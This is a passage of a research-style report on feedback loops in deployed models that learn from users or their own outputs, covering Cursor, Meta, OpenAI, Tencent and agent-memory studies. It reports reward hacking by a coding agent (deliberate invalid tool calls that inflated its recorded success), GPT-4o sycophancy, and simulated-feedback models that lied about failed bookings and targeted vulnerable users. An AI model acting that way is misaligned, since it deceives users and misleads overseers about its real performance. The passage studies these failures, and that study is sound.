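A false alarm can corrupt the record in the opposite direction. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care and the patient dies early, which appears to confirm the prediction. Adam and colleagues simulated yearly updates from 1999 to 2019 on about 31,000 intensive-care records, making the extreme assumption that every false alarm became a recorded death. Under these conditions, accuracy on the recorded outcomes can look stable or even improve while the model gets worse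 at identifying who is really at risk.

The most effective remedy tested on these records was to leave every patient the model had flagged out of the update. The model could still learn from deaths it had failed to predict, but it would get no new evidence about the patients it flags, just as the lender gets none about the applicants it rejects. On a separate set of income data, updating more often did significant extra harm when the operator kept only a recent window of data, but not when it kept all the old data. Forgetting older data also made the loop worse in the policing model.

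Both hospital studies are simulations, so they show that the mechanisms could be serious but not how often they occur. Retrospective records can't establish the frequency either. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* acknowledges that rapid treatment after a severe triage score may prevent harm, making a correct score look wrong, and that fully accounting for this effect would require a prospective study. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still lacks a systematic science of retraining.

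### The price of random choices

An operator can recover missing outcomes through exploration, which means making some choices at random, including ones the model would normally reject. It must log the probability of each choice, called its propensity. Propensity weighting then extends the patrol correction to any such decision. Suppose *n* people apply for a loan. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the logged chance that the bank accepts applicant *i*, let *O*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let *Y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the applicant would default. The estimated default rate for all applicants is

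$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{O_i\,Y_i}{e_i}.$$

It is correct on average because each applicant's chance of appearing in the sum cancels the weight. A single estimate can still be far off. If everyone has the same chance *e* of acceptance and the true default rate is *p*, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p}{e}-p^2\right)}.$$

For 1,000 applicants with a true default rate of 30%, greater precision requires many more bad loans:

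| Chance of acceptance | Loans made | Expected defaults | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 2 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 1.4 |

If an applicant had a 2% chance of acceptance, a default by that applicant counts as 50 defaults. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* lowers the error in the top row to about 10 points. Capping the largest weights also makes the estimate steadier, but biases it. Because the applicants and the economy change, the operator of a continual learner has to keep exploring and paying for the defaults that result.

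On a video site, adding randomness mostly leads to a few dull recommendations. In lending, the 30 people who default in the second row may end up with debts and damaged credit records, although the other 70 repay loans that the bank would otherwise have refused them. A lender can sometimes avoid adding randomness by using variation that already exists. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between the decision-makers to whom cases are assigned. If chance determines whether similar applicants see a strict loan officer or a lenient one, the lenient officer's files contain some of the outcomes missing from the strict officer's files. Outcomes for applicants whom every officer would reject remain unobserved.

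Random patrols can expose people to searches and arrests just to collect data, and they take officers away from places where residents have asked for help. Randomly withholding a treatment that doctors believe a patient needs would be indefensible in most cases. Adam and colleagues suggest a gentler use of randomization, in which the hospital picks a small random group of patients and records the doctor's opinion just before and just after the doctor sees the prediction. This measures how much the prediction changes the doctor's opinion without denying anyone care, but it can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

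## What has happened in language-model products that learn from their users?

Much of the public evidence about language-model products that train on live use comes from the companies that run them. These companies usually judge the results by the same kind of user behaviour they train on. A better score can therefore mean that the model became more useful, or only that it became better at getting users to behave that way.

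### Coding assistants

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two models on feedback from its users. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor says Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company says it released new versions throughout the day and trained on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes on similar traffic, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. So the model seems mainly to have stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. This is adaptation, because the rejections showed when programmers didn't want help.

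The second model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor trains it:

- The current version works for users while the software collects billions of tokens of their interactions.
- Programs convert users' reactions into rewards, and a training run adjusts all the model's weights.
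- The company tests the new version for regressions, partly on its own benchmark, and releases it if the results are good.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the version being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In Cursor's own live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error. An edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence of success than a click, but users' feedback typically arrives within an hour, so an edit could count as a success before anyone finds a bug in it.

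Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its rewards. The first involved tool calls, which the agent uses to do things like read a file. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns one point and a failure loses one. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time then averages −0.6 points, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Training therefore lowers the probability of real attempts at such tasks, which raises the probability of invalid calls.

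Discarding these examples also makes the agent look better. If it completes 90% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, its recorded success rate is 55%. If it instead makes broken calls on all the hard tasks, those tasks are discarded and its recorded rate rises to 90%, even though it completes ten fewer tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other flaw let the agent avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Without a correction, the agent would have ended up editing far less often. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward, but Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found the broken calls.

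They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work isn't done. The broken calls are a partial counterexample. Users could see that a task had failed, but their dissatisfaction didn't affect the reward because the software had discarded the example.

The edits that users kept suggest some adaptation, and the two flaws are clear cases of exploitation. Cursor's figures can't show whether Composer also amplifies its own habits over many updates. Users' codebases increasingly contain code written by earlier versions of Composer, and a programmer may keep an edit partly because it matches that code.

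A model can exploit flaws in its training tasks even without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes artificial tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the agent recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such workarounds with automated monitoring agents.

Tencent's code-completion system learns from finished code instead of ratings. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that the software records the text before and after the cursor when it requests a suggestion. Once the programmer has moved on, the software treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. Another language model then trims that answer to a suitable length.

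Over five months, the acceptance rate of the model's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent Cloud developers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. The training data came from Tencent's own developers, so the second result is a useful test of whether the improvement carries over to other users. The share of code written by the model also rose in both groups, so the acceptance rate didn't rise just because the model made fewer suggestions.

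However, if a programmer accepts a suggestion unchanged, the model's own text becomes the "correct answer". The model wrote 38.3% of the internal developers' code by the end, so this could happen often. Dong and colleagues describe checks for errors, passwords and malicious code, but no step that removes or labels accepted suggestions. They also reduce the number of edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, because these are often large pasted blocks. By the information test, some of those edits would be the most valuable in the log.

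The result is probably adaptation, mixed with an unknown amount of learning from the model's own outputs. It doesn't show what repeated rounds of training would do, because the main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and Dong and colleagues attribute the monthly gains to better extraction and filtering.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

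A day later, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

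Changes that are harmless on their own can combine this way. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.08. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.12 lower. With all three, it scores 0.04 higher, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, so OpenAI released it.

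The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had just added those ratings to training. A model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering users would do well on that part of the test. The testers' doubts were better evidence because they didn't come from the ratings used to train the model.

By OpenAI's account, the update exploited a flawed signal. How much the ratings contributed is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without them. OpenAI also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings were reactions to ChatGPT's own replies, so earlier outputs did shape the training, but a single bad update can't show whether flattery was growing from one round to the next.

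### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta published the measurements that are missing from the GPT-4o case. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it to train versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but gave different weights to predicted hearts. In a live test, each one answered at least a million prompts:

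| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 0.72% | — |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain is wide, from just under 1% to about 19%.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average message. The model trained most strongly on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

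The goodbyes explain little of the increase, although they are the most visible flaw. If they kept receiving hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% must come from something else. Han and colleagues found that the model had also become more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

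The reward model predicted changes in hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users. Hearts also rose when the researchers trained for them. But a heart is an incomplete measure of quality, so the chatbot could get more of them while becoming less helpful. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to stay active, but this correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay.

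The experiment therefore shows that the model partly adapted to users' real taste for warmth, but also exploited the signal. Han and colleagues don't report what happens when a company keeps retraining on the hearts users give each new version.

Written feedback can be more precise than a heart reaction. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting each follow-up message into separate points and deciding how, if at all, the model should learn from each. This would help when a message combines a correction with praise, but it can't recover feelings the user didn't write down.

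### When a few users reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down.

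Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that it had booked the trip. In another, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as using drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded it for doing so.

When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and gave them that encouragement, while treating almost everyone else normally. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see two of these users on average, but would have a 13% chance of seeing none. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

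The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in existing safety data improved the model's test scores but otherwise did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in several settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the error and instead talked users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

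Each round of training used new information from the simulated users' ratings, so the model was exploiting a flawed signal, not only learning from its own outputs. In Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, by contrast, the newer answer won regardless of its content.

The results show that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. They also described the vulnerable users to the model as gullible or overdependent, but report that the results held without those descriptions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar problems.

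### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a model's habit getting back into a company's training data through model-written text, though users didn't supply the reward in this case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI found this while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, after a safety researcher who had seen a few such words in replies asked for them to be included in the check.

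Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its replies averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't.

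During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which model-written answers, some mentioning goblins, are used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the word. It found many such answers in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it identified similar habits of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

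OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It never offered that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding product, Codex.

This was amplification, since nothing in the world justified more frequent mentions of goblins. The flawed reward came first, and training on the models' own answers probably helped the habit persist. GPT-5.5 doesn't prove this second step, because the old reward may also have been active during part of its training. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train two models with the same reward and leave the reused answers out of one, but its account includes no such comparison.

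### Do users become more alike?

A product can also change its users, whose later messages and ratings become training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lock a population into false beliefs. Its theory involves the same kind of double counting as the restaurant reviews, but with an AI between the reviewers. Each of *N* − 1 people gathers evidence and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. Everyone then treats the announcement as independent evidence, even though it includes their earlier reports.

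Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight that each person gives the AI's. For every unit of confidence that the AI announces, each person takes on *λ*<sub>2</sub> units and reports them back, so the amount that returns to the AI is

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this number exceeds 1, old evidence multiplies faster than new evidence arrives, and the group grows more certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth.

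With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. An AI would normally give each person less weight as the number of people grows, so a product with millions of users would not necessarily cross it more easily. If the AI gave all of them together the weight of one person, (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub> would equal 1. The group would then go wrong only if *λ*<sub>2</sub> exceeded 1, meaning that people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow.

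To look for the effect in real use, they analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. For two random concepts *u* and *v*, let *T*<sub>uv</sub> be the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both, and *T* the number in the whole tree. Their measure of diversity is

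$$D = 1 - \frac{\ln \mathbb{E}\left[T/T_{uv}\right]}{\ln T}.$$

It equals 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

Over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Other measures gave weaker results for the last switch, and one gave the opposite result. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found lower diversity after switches on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

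A sudden turn at the date of a switch to a new model version makes slow social trends a less likely explanation. But the new version differs in many ways, including its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss. Any of these could change what people ask, even if OpenAI had never trained the model on user data. WildChat was also a separate website that used OpenAI's models, and Qiu and colleagues can't confirm that OpenAI trained on its conversations.

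The study is therefore early evidence that version changes affect what users write about, but it doesn't establish self-consumption. Qiu and colleagues are similarly cautious in describing it. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, which could provide stronger evidence than public logs. A company could train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent user data, randomly assign people to them, and compare what those people write over the following months.

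## Can a system with fixed weights still consume its own outputs?

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI changed their models' weights, but a closed loop doesn't require that. A model's output depends on the text in its context as well as on its weights. If software saves what the model writes and later puts it back into the context, earlier outputs shape later ones. Three kinds of store can do this:

- A memory of past episodes: the software saves each task with the model's answer, then retrieves the most similar cases as examples for new tasks.
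- Notes: the model writes lessons or instructions for itself and revises them as it works.
- A searchable document collection: the model looks up documents before answering, and its own answers end up among them.

Suppose the support company freezes its assistant's weights and then cuts the refund period from 30 days to 14. The assistant tells a customer "30 days", and the mistake returns:

| | Past episodes | Notes | Document collection |
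|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The software saves the question and the reply | The model notes that refunds are open for 30 days | The company posts the reply as a help article |
| Retrieved | A similar question brings up the saved case | The software adds the notes to the next context | A search for "refund" finds the article |
| Imitated | The model copies the old reply | The model follows its note | The model repeats the article |
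| Written again | The software saves a second matching case | The model rewrites the note as a firm rule | The company posts a second article |

Later lookups find several records that agree but all come from the same mistake. Luo and colleagues could undo the harm from reading degraded text by clearing the context, but here later lookups would bring the text back into the context from the store.

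### Agents that copy their past answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested episode memories on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and another identified attacks on network devices. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The success rates depended on what the software added to the memory:

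| Episodes added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a retrieved case resembled the new task, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that case. To check whether stored errors caused the harm, the researchers retrieved the same driving cases but replaced the agent's paths with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every case or relied on a language model's approval to decide which to store.

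Whether deleting episodes helped also depended on the quality of the judge. Xiong and colleagues removed episodes that had been retrieved several times and led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, success rose on all three tasks, to 67.7% for network attacks. When a language model judged the results, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Simply deleting rarely retrieved episodes shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered success by at most 1.5 percentage points.

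### Why the verdict has to come from outside

A small calculation shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose an assistant answers 40% of questions correctly without memory. With memory, it copies a retrieved answer 80% of the time and otherwise relies on its weights. If a share *m* of stored answers is correct, the share of correct new answers is

$$r = 0.8\,m + 0.2 \times 0.4.$$

A judge stores correct answers with probability *k*<sub>1</sub> and wrong ones with probability *k*<sub>0</sub>, so the correct share among newly stored answers is

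$$m' = \frac{r\,k_1}{r\,k_1 + (1-r)\,k_0}.$$

In the long run, the two shares settle at these values:

| Judge | Correct stored answers | Correct new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never stores a wrong answer | 100% | 88% |
| Stores every correct answer and half of the wrong ones | 88% | 78% |
| Stores right and wrong answers equally often | 40% | 40% |
| Stores wrong answers twice as often as right ones | 8% | 14% |

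If the judge can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, the memory ends up no better than the weights, even if every answer in it was correct at the start. That fits the losses Xiong and colleagues saw when agents stored everything.

A model's own judgement can be informative, because recognising a mistake may be easier than avoiding it. This may be why a language model's approval nearly doubled success on hospital records. But if the judge's weights contain the 30-day refund period, the judge will approve wrong replies and reject correct ones, as in the bottom row. A customer's complaint or an employee's correction can reveal the mistake.

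In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of keeping notes with the same fixed model on two financial benchmarks. When given the correct answer after each question, both methods beat the model without notes on both benchmarks. Without the answers, three of the four results were worse than the model without notes. The exception was a gain of 11 points by their own method, ACE, on a test of financial calculations, so outside answers aren't always necessary for a gain. ACE also raised average success from 42.4% to 59.5% on tasks in simulated apps without correct answers, but there the agent could see whether its code had worked.

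### Learning from feedback after each episode

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether the kind of feedback a business already collects is enough. Its agents handled 97 banking requests from simulated customers and could search about 700 policy documents. A program checked whether the final database entries were correct. Each agent started with an empty memory and went through the full set of requests four times.

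The study compared verdicts, which showed the agent only whether it had succeeded, with corrections, which also gave it the right sequence of actions after a failure. The agent could save notes only after the conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived, so a confident mistake made during the conversation didn't enter its memory. If the agent failed and received only a verdict, it could record what to avoid but not claim to know the right action.

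| Model and feedback | Average success | Requests solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | — |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

The evidence that corrections help is fairly strong. With them, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without memory, and its success rate rose between attempts while the weights stayed the same. Verdicts alone added 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. With verdicts alone, the model solved only five of those 84 requests, and another run without memory might have solved a few by luck.

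These agents received the same requests again, each time in a fresh conversation, so the experiment shows learning about recurring situations, not new ones. The feedback was always correct, and each condition ran once. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

### When the model rewrites its notes

A model that keeps rewriting its memory can lose the outside evidence stored there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. ACE avoids such rewrites by keeping separate entries. The model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them and removes duplicates.

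Loss can also be gradual. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that a model's notes can deteriorate even when it writes them from correct solutions. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. After ten rounds of updating its notes puzzle by puzzle, with the solutions available, it solved only ten of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes may have been lucky. In a larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average success fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

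They then varied what the model could do at each update, using the same solutions in the same order:

| What happens at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| It can see old notes but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| It can add and delete notes but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It can only add notes and can't see old ones | 70.0% |
| The software keeps the full solutions instead of notes | 76.6% |

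Hiding the old notes stops each update from building on the previous one. When the model could only add notes, this raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. The remaining gap to the last row comes from information lost when the model first summarised each solution. As with training data, keeping the original evidence works better than replacing it with the model's latest version of it.

The problem persists with stronger models. Four recent models with full control over their notes improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory than without it (48% compared with 40%).

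Keeping full episodes helped in these tests but hurt in Xiong and colleagues' "store everything" condition. This is probably because Zhang, Lin and colleagues used successful or correct episodes, while Xiong and colleagues' agents also stored their failures. Keeping full episodes can't work indefinitely, because the collection will eventually outgrow the context.

### Searching a collection that contains the model's answers

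*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated the third kind of store. Five fixed language models answered questions using fixed search methods, and the researchers added the answers to the searchable collection. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results. If every model added one answer per round, each question would have had about 50 generated documents by then, so volume alone could explain much of the low human share.

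A correct document became less likely to appear in the top five results, but the models' answer accuracy stayed about the same. By the tenth round, the search results were almost all correct for questions the models answered correctly and almost all incorrect for questions they got wrong. Few answers changed after that. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the wrong answers had become harder to correct. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) also reports stable accuracy when generated pages made up 67% of a collection but over 80% of what the search returned.

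Search programs may add to the effect by ranking generated text above human text with a similar meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) links this preference to generated text's lower perplexity, which means it is more predictable to a language model. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes that explanation because perplexity did not predict the preferences it measured. It found that training on one popular search dataset created a preference for generated text, while training on another shifted the preference towards human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also traces the preference to training, specifically to labels that make superficial features look like signs of relevance. So the bias isn't inevitable, but training a search program on a collection full of generated text can reinforce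 it.

### Grok finds its own posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" during a series of antisemitic posts on X (The Intercept, 2025). A few days later, xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. The company changed Grok's instructions to mitigate the problem.

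According to xAI, an earlier Grok output came back to the model through web search, without retraining. The search results accurately showed that Grok had used the name, but Grok mistakenly treated a report of its past behaviour as the answer to a question about its identity. A filter that removed only AI-written pages might not have helped, because people also wrote about the incident.

Generated text can reach other companies' models in the same way. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes tests in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and repeated a debunked claim about a historian. Such citations still seem rare. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia* gives one estimate that Grokipedia accounts for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations.

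### Memory compared with weights

A new memory entry can affect the next conversation, while even Cursor's unusually fast training cycle takes hours. Fast memory updates help when a refund policy changes, but a wrong entry can reach customers before anyone has tested it. Safety tests of the frozen weights don't cover such entries.

Memory is much easier to inspect than model weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found an entry in a shopping agent's notes that made it keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Removing that entry raised the agent's success rate. When OpenAI traced the goblin habit, it had no comparable entry to delete.

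Deleting an entry doesn't always undo its effects, however. If the assistant has copied the 30-day refund period into 50 later episodes, those copies remain. Restoring an older version of the whole memory would remove them, along with everything useful the assistant had learned since.

Replacing the model may not help, because one model can use another's notes. When Mistral Large used the notes Claude Sonnet 5 had built from corrections, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%. Tablan and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an organisation can keep what its agents have learned when it changes models. The organisation would also keep any mistakes in the notes, and the new model could repeat them as early as its first conversation.

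## How can an operator tell which of the two is happening?

An operator usually has a long log of what a system did and how people responded. If the system reacts to people by a fixed rule, very different explanations can fit that log equally well, and a longer log won't help the operator tell them apart. Control engineers face the same problem when they study a machine using records made while a controller was running it.

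### Why the log may not be enough

Take a thermostat that controls a heater. Let *y*<sub>t</sub> be how many degrees a room is above its target in hour *t*, and *u*<sub>t</sub> how far the heater is above its normal setting:

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad u_t = -K y_t.$$

Here *a* is the share of a deviation that would remain after an hour with the heater at its normal setting, *b* is the heater's effect, and *K* is how strongly the thermostat reacts. Combining the equations gives

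$$y_{t+1} = (a - bK)\,y_t + \text{noise}.$$

If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.8, then *a* − *bK* = 0.5. The log reveals only that half of each deviation is gone an hour later, and all of these rooms would produce it:

| *a* | *b* | What the room would do without the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Return slowly to its target |
| 0.5 | 0 | Return quickly, because the heater has no effect anyway |
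| 1.3 | 1.0 | Drift further away, by 30% an hour |

Even an engineer who knows *K* can't tell which room it is. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) gives the general rule that identification isn't feasible when feedback is constant and there is no outside disturbance. For a deployed model, *y* is people's behaviour, *u* is what the model does, and retraining acts as the thermostat. The log may then be as consistent with the model having no influence on people as with it having a great deal. The earlier estimate of influence from two successive updates avoided this problem only by assuming that nothing else had changed.

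A simple correlation can have the opposite sign from the true effect. When somebody opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat turns the heater up, so the log shows more heating when the room is colder. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that feedback makes the input correlated with the noise, which violates an assumption of the standard methods.

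The engineer can solve the problem by flipping a coin every hour and setting the heater one unit above or below the level the thermostat would set. The room is then one degree warmer on average after a "higher" hour than after a "lower" one. Since those settings differ by two units, *b* is 0.5, and *a* is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Smaller changes bother people less but require more data. With changes a tenth of the size, the same precision takes 100 times as many hours.

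The changes must also be varied enough, which engineers call persistent excitation. If the engineer strictly alternated between higher and lower, each setting would be the opposite of the one before, and nobody could separate its effect from a delayed effect of the previous setting. Choosing each setting by coin flip avoids this problem. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a sufficiently varied signal makes closed-loop data informative enough to identify a common class of linear systems. A bank that approves some loans at random adds such a signal.

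### Using assumptions instead of an experiment

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace outside variation. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to use one snapshot of a site's ratings to separate people's own ratings from those a recommender had induced. They say this is impossible without strong assumptions, so they assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user already rates highly, that users accept a constant share *α* of its suggestions, and that the recommender's effects never dominate users' own tastes.

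A table of ratings can be broken down into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one war film to like others. Under these assumptions, feedback turns a pattern of true strength *s* into one of strength

$$s_{\text{observed}} = \frac{s}{1-\alpha s^2}.$$

With *α* = 1, a strength of 0.1 barely changes, 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.9 becomes 4.7. Feedback exaggerates strong patterns far more than weak ones, and the method reverses the formula to recover *s*. Sinha and colleagues then estimated what share of each site's ratings the feedback had affected:

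| Ratings | Apparently affected |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, no recommender) | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, with download counts hidden | 11% |
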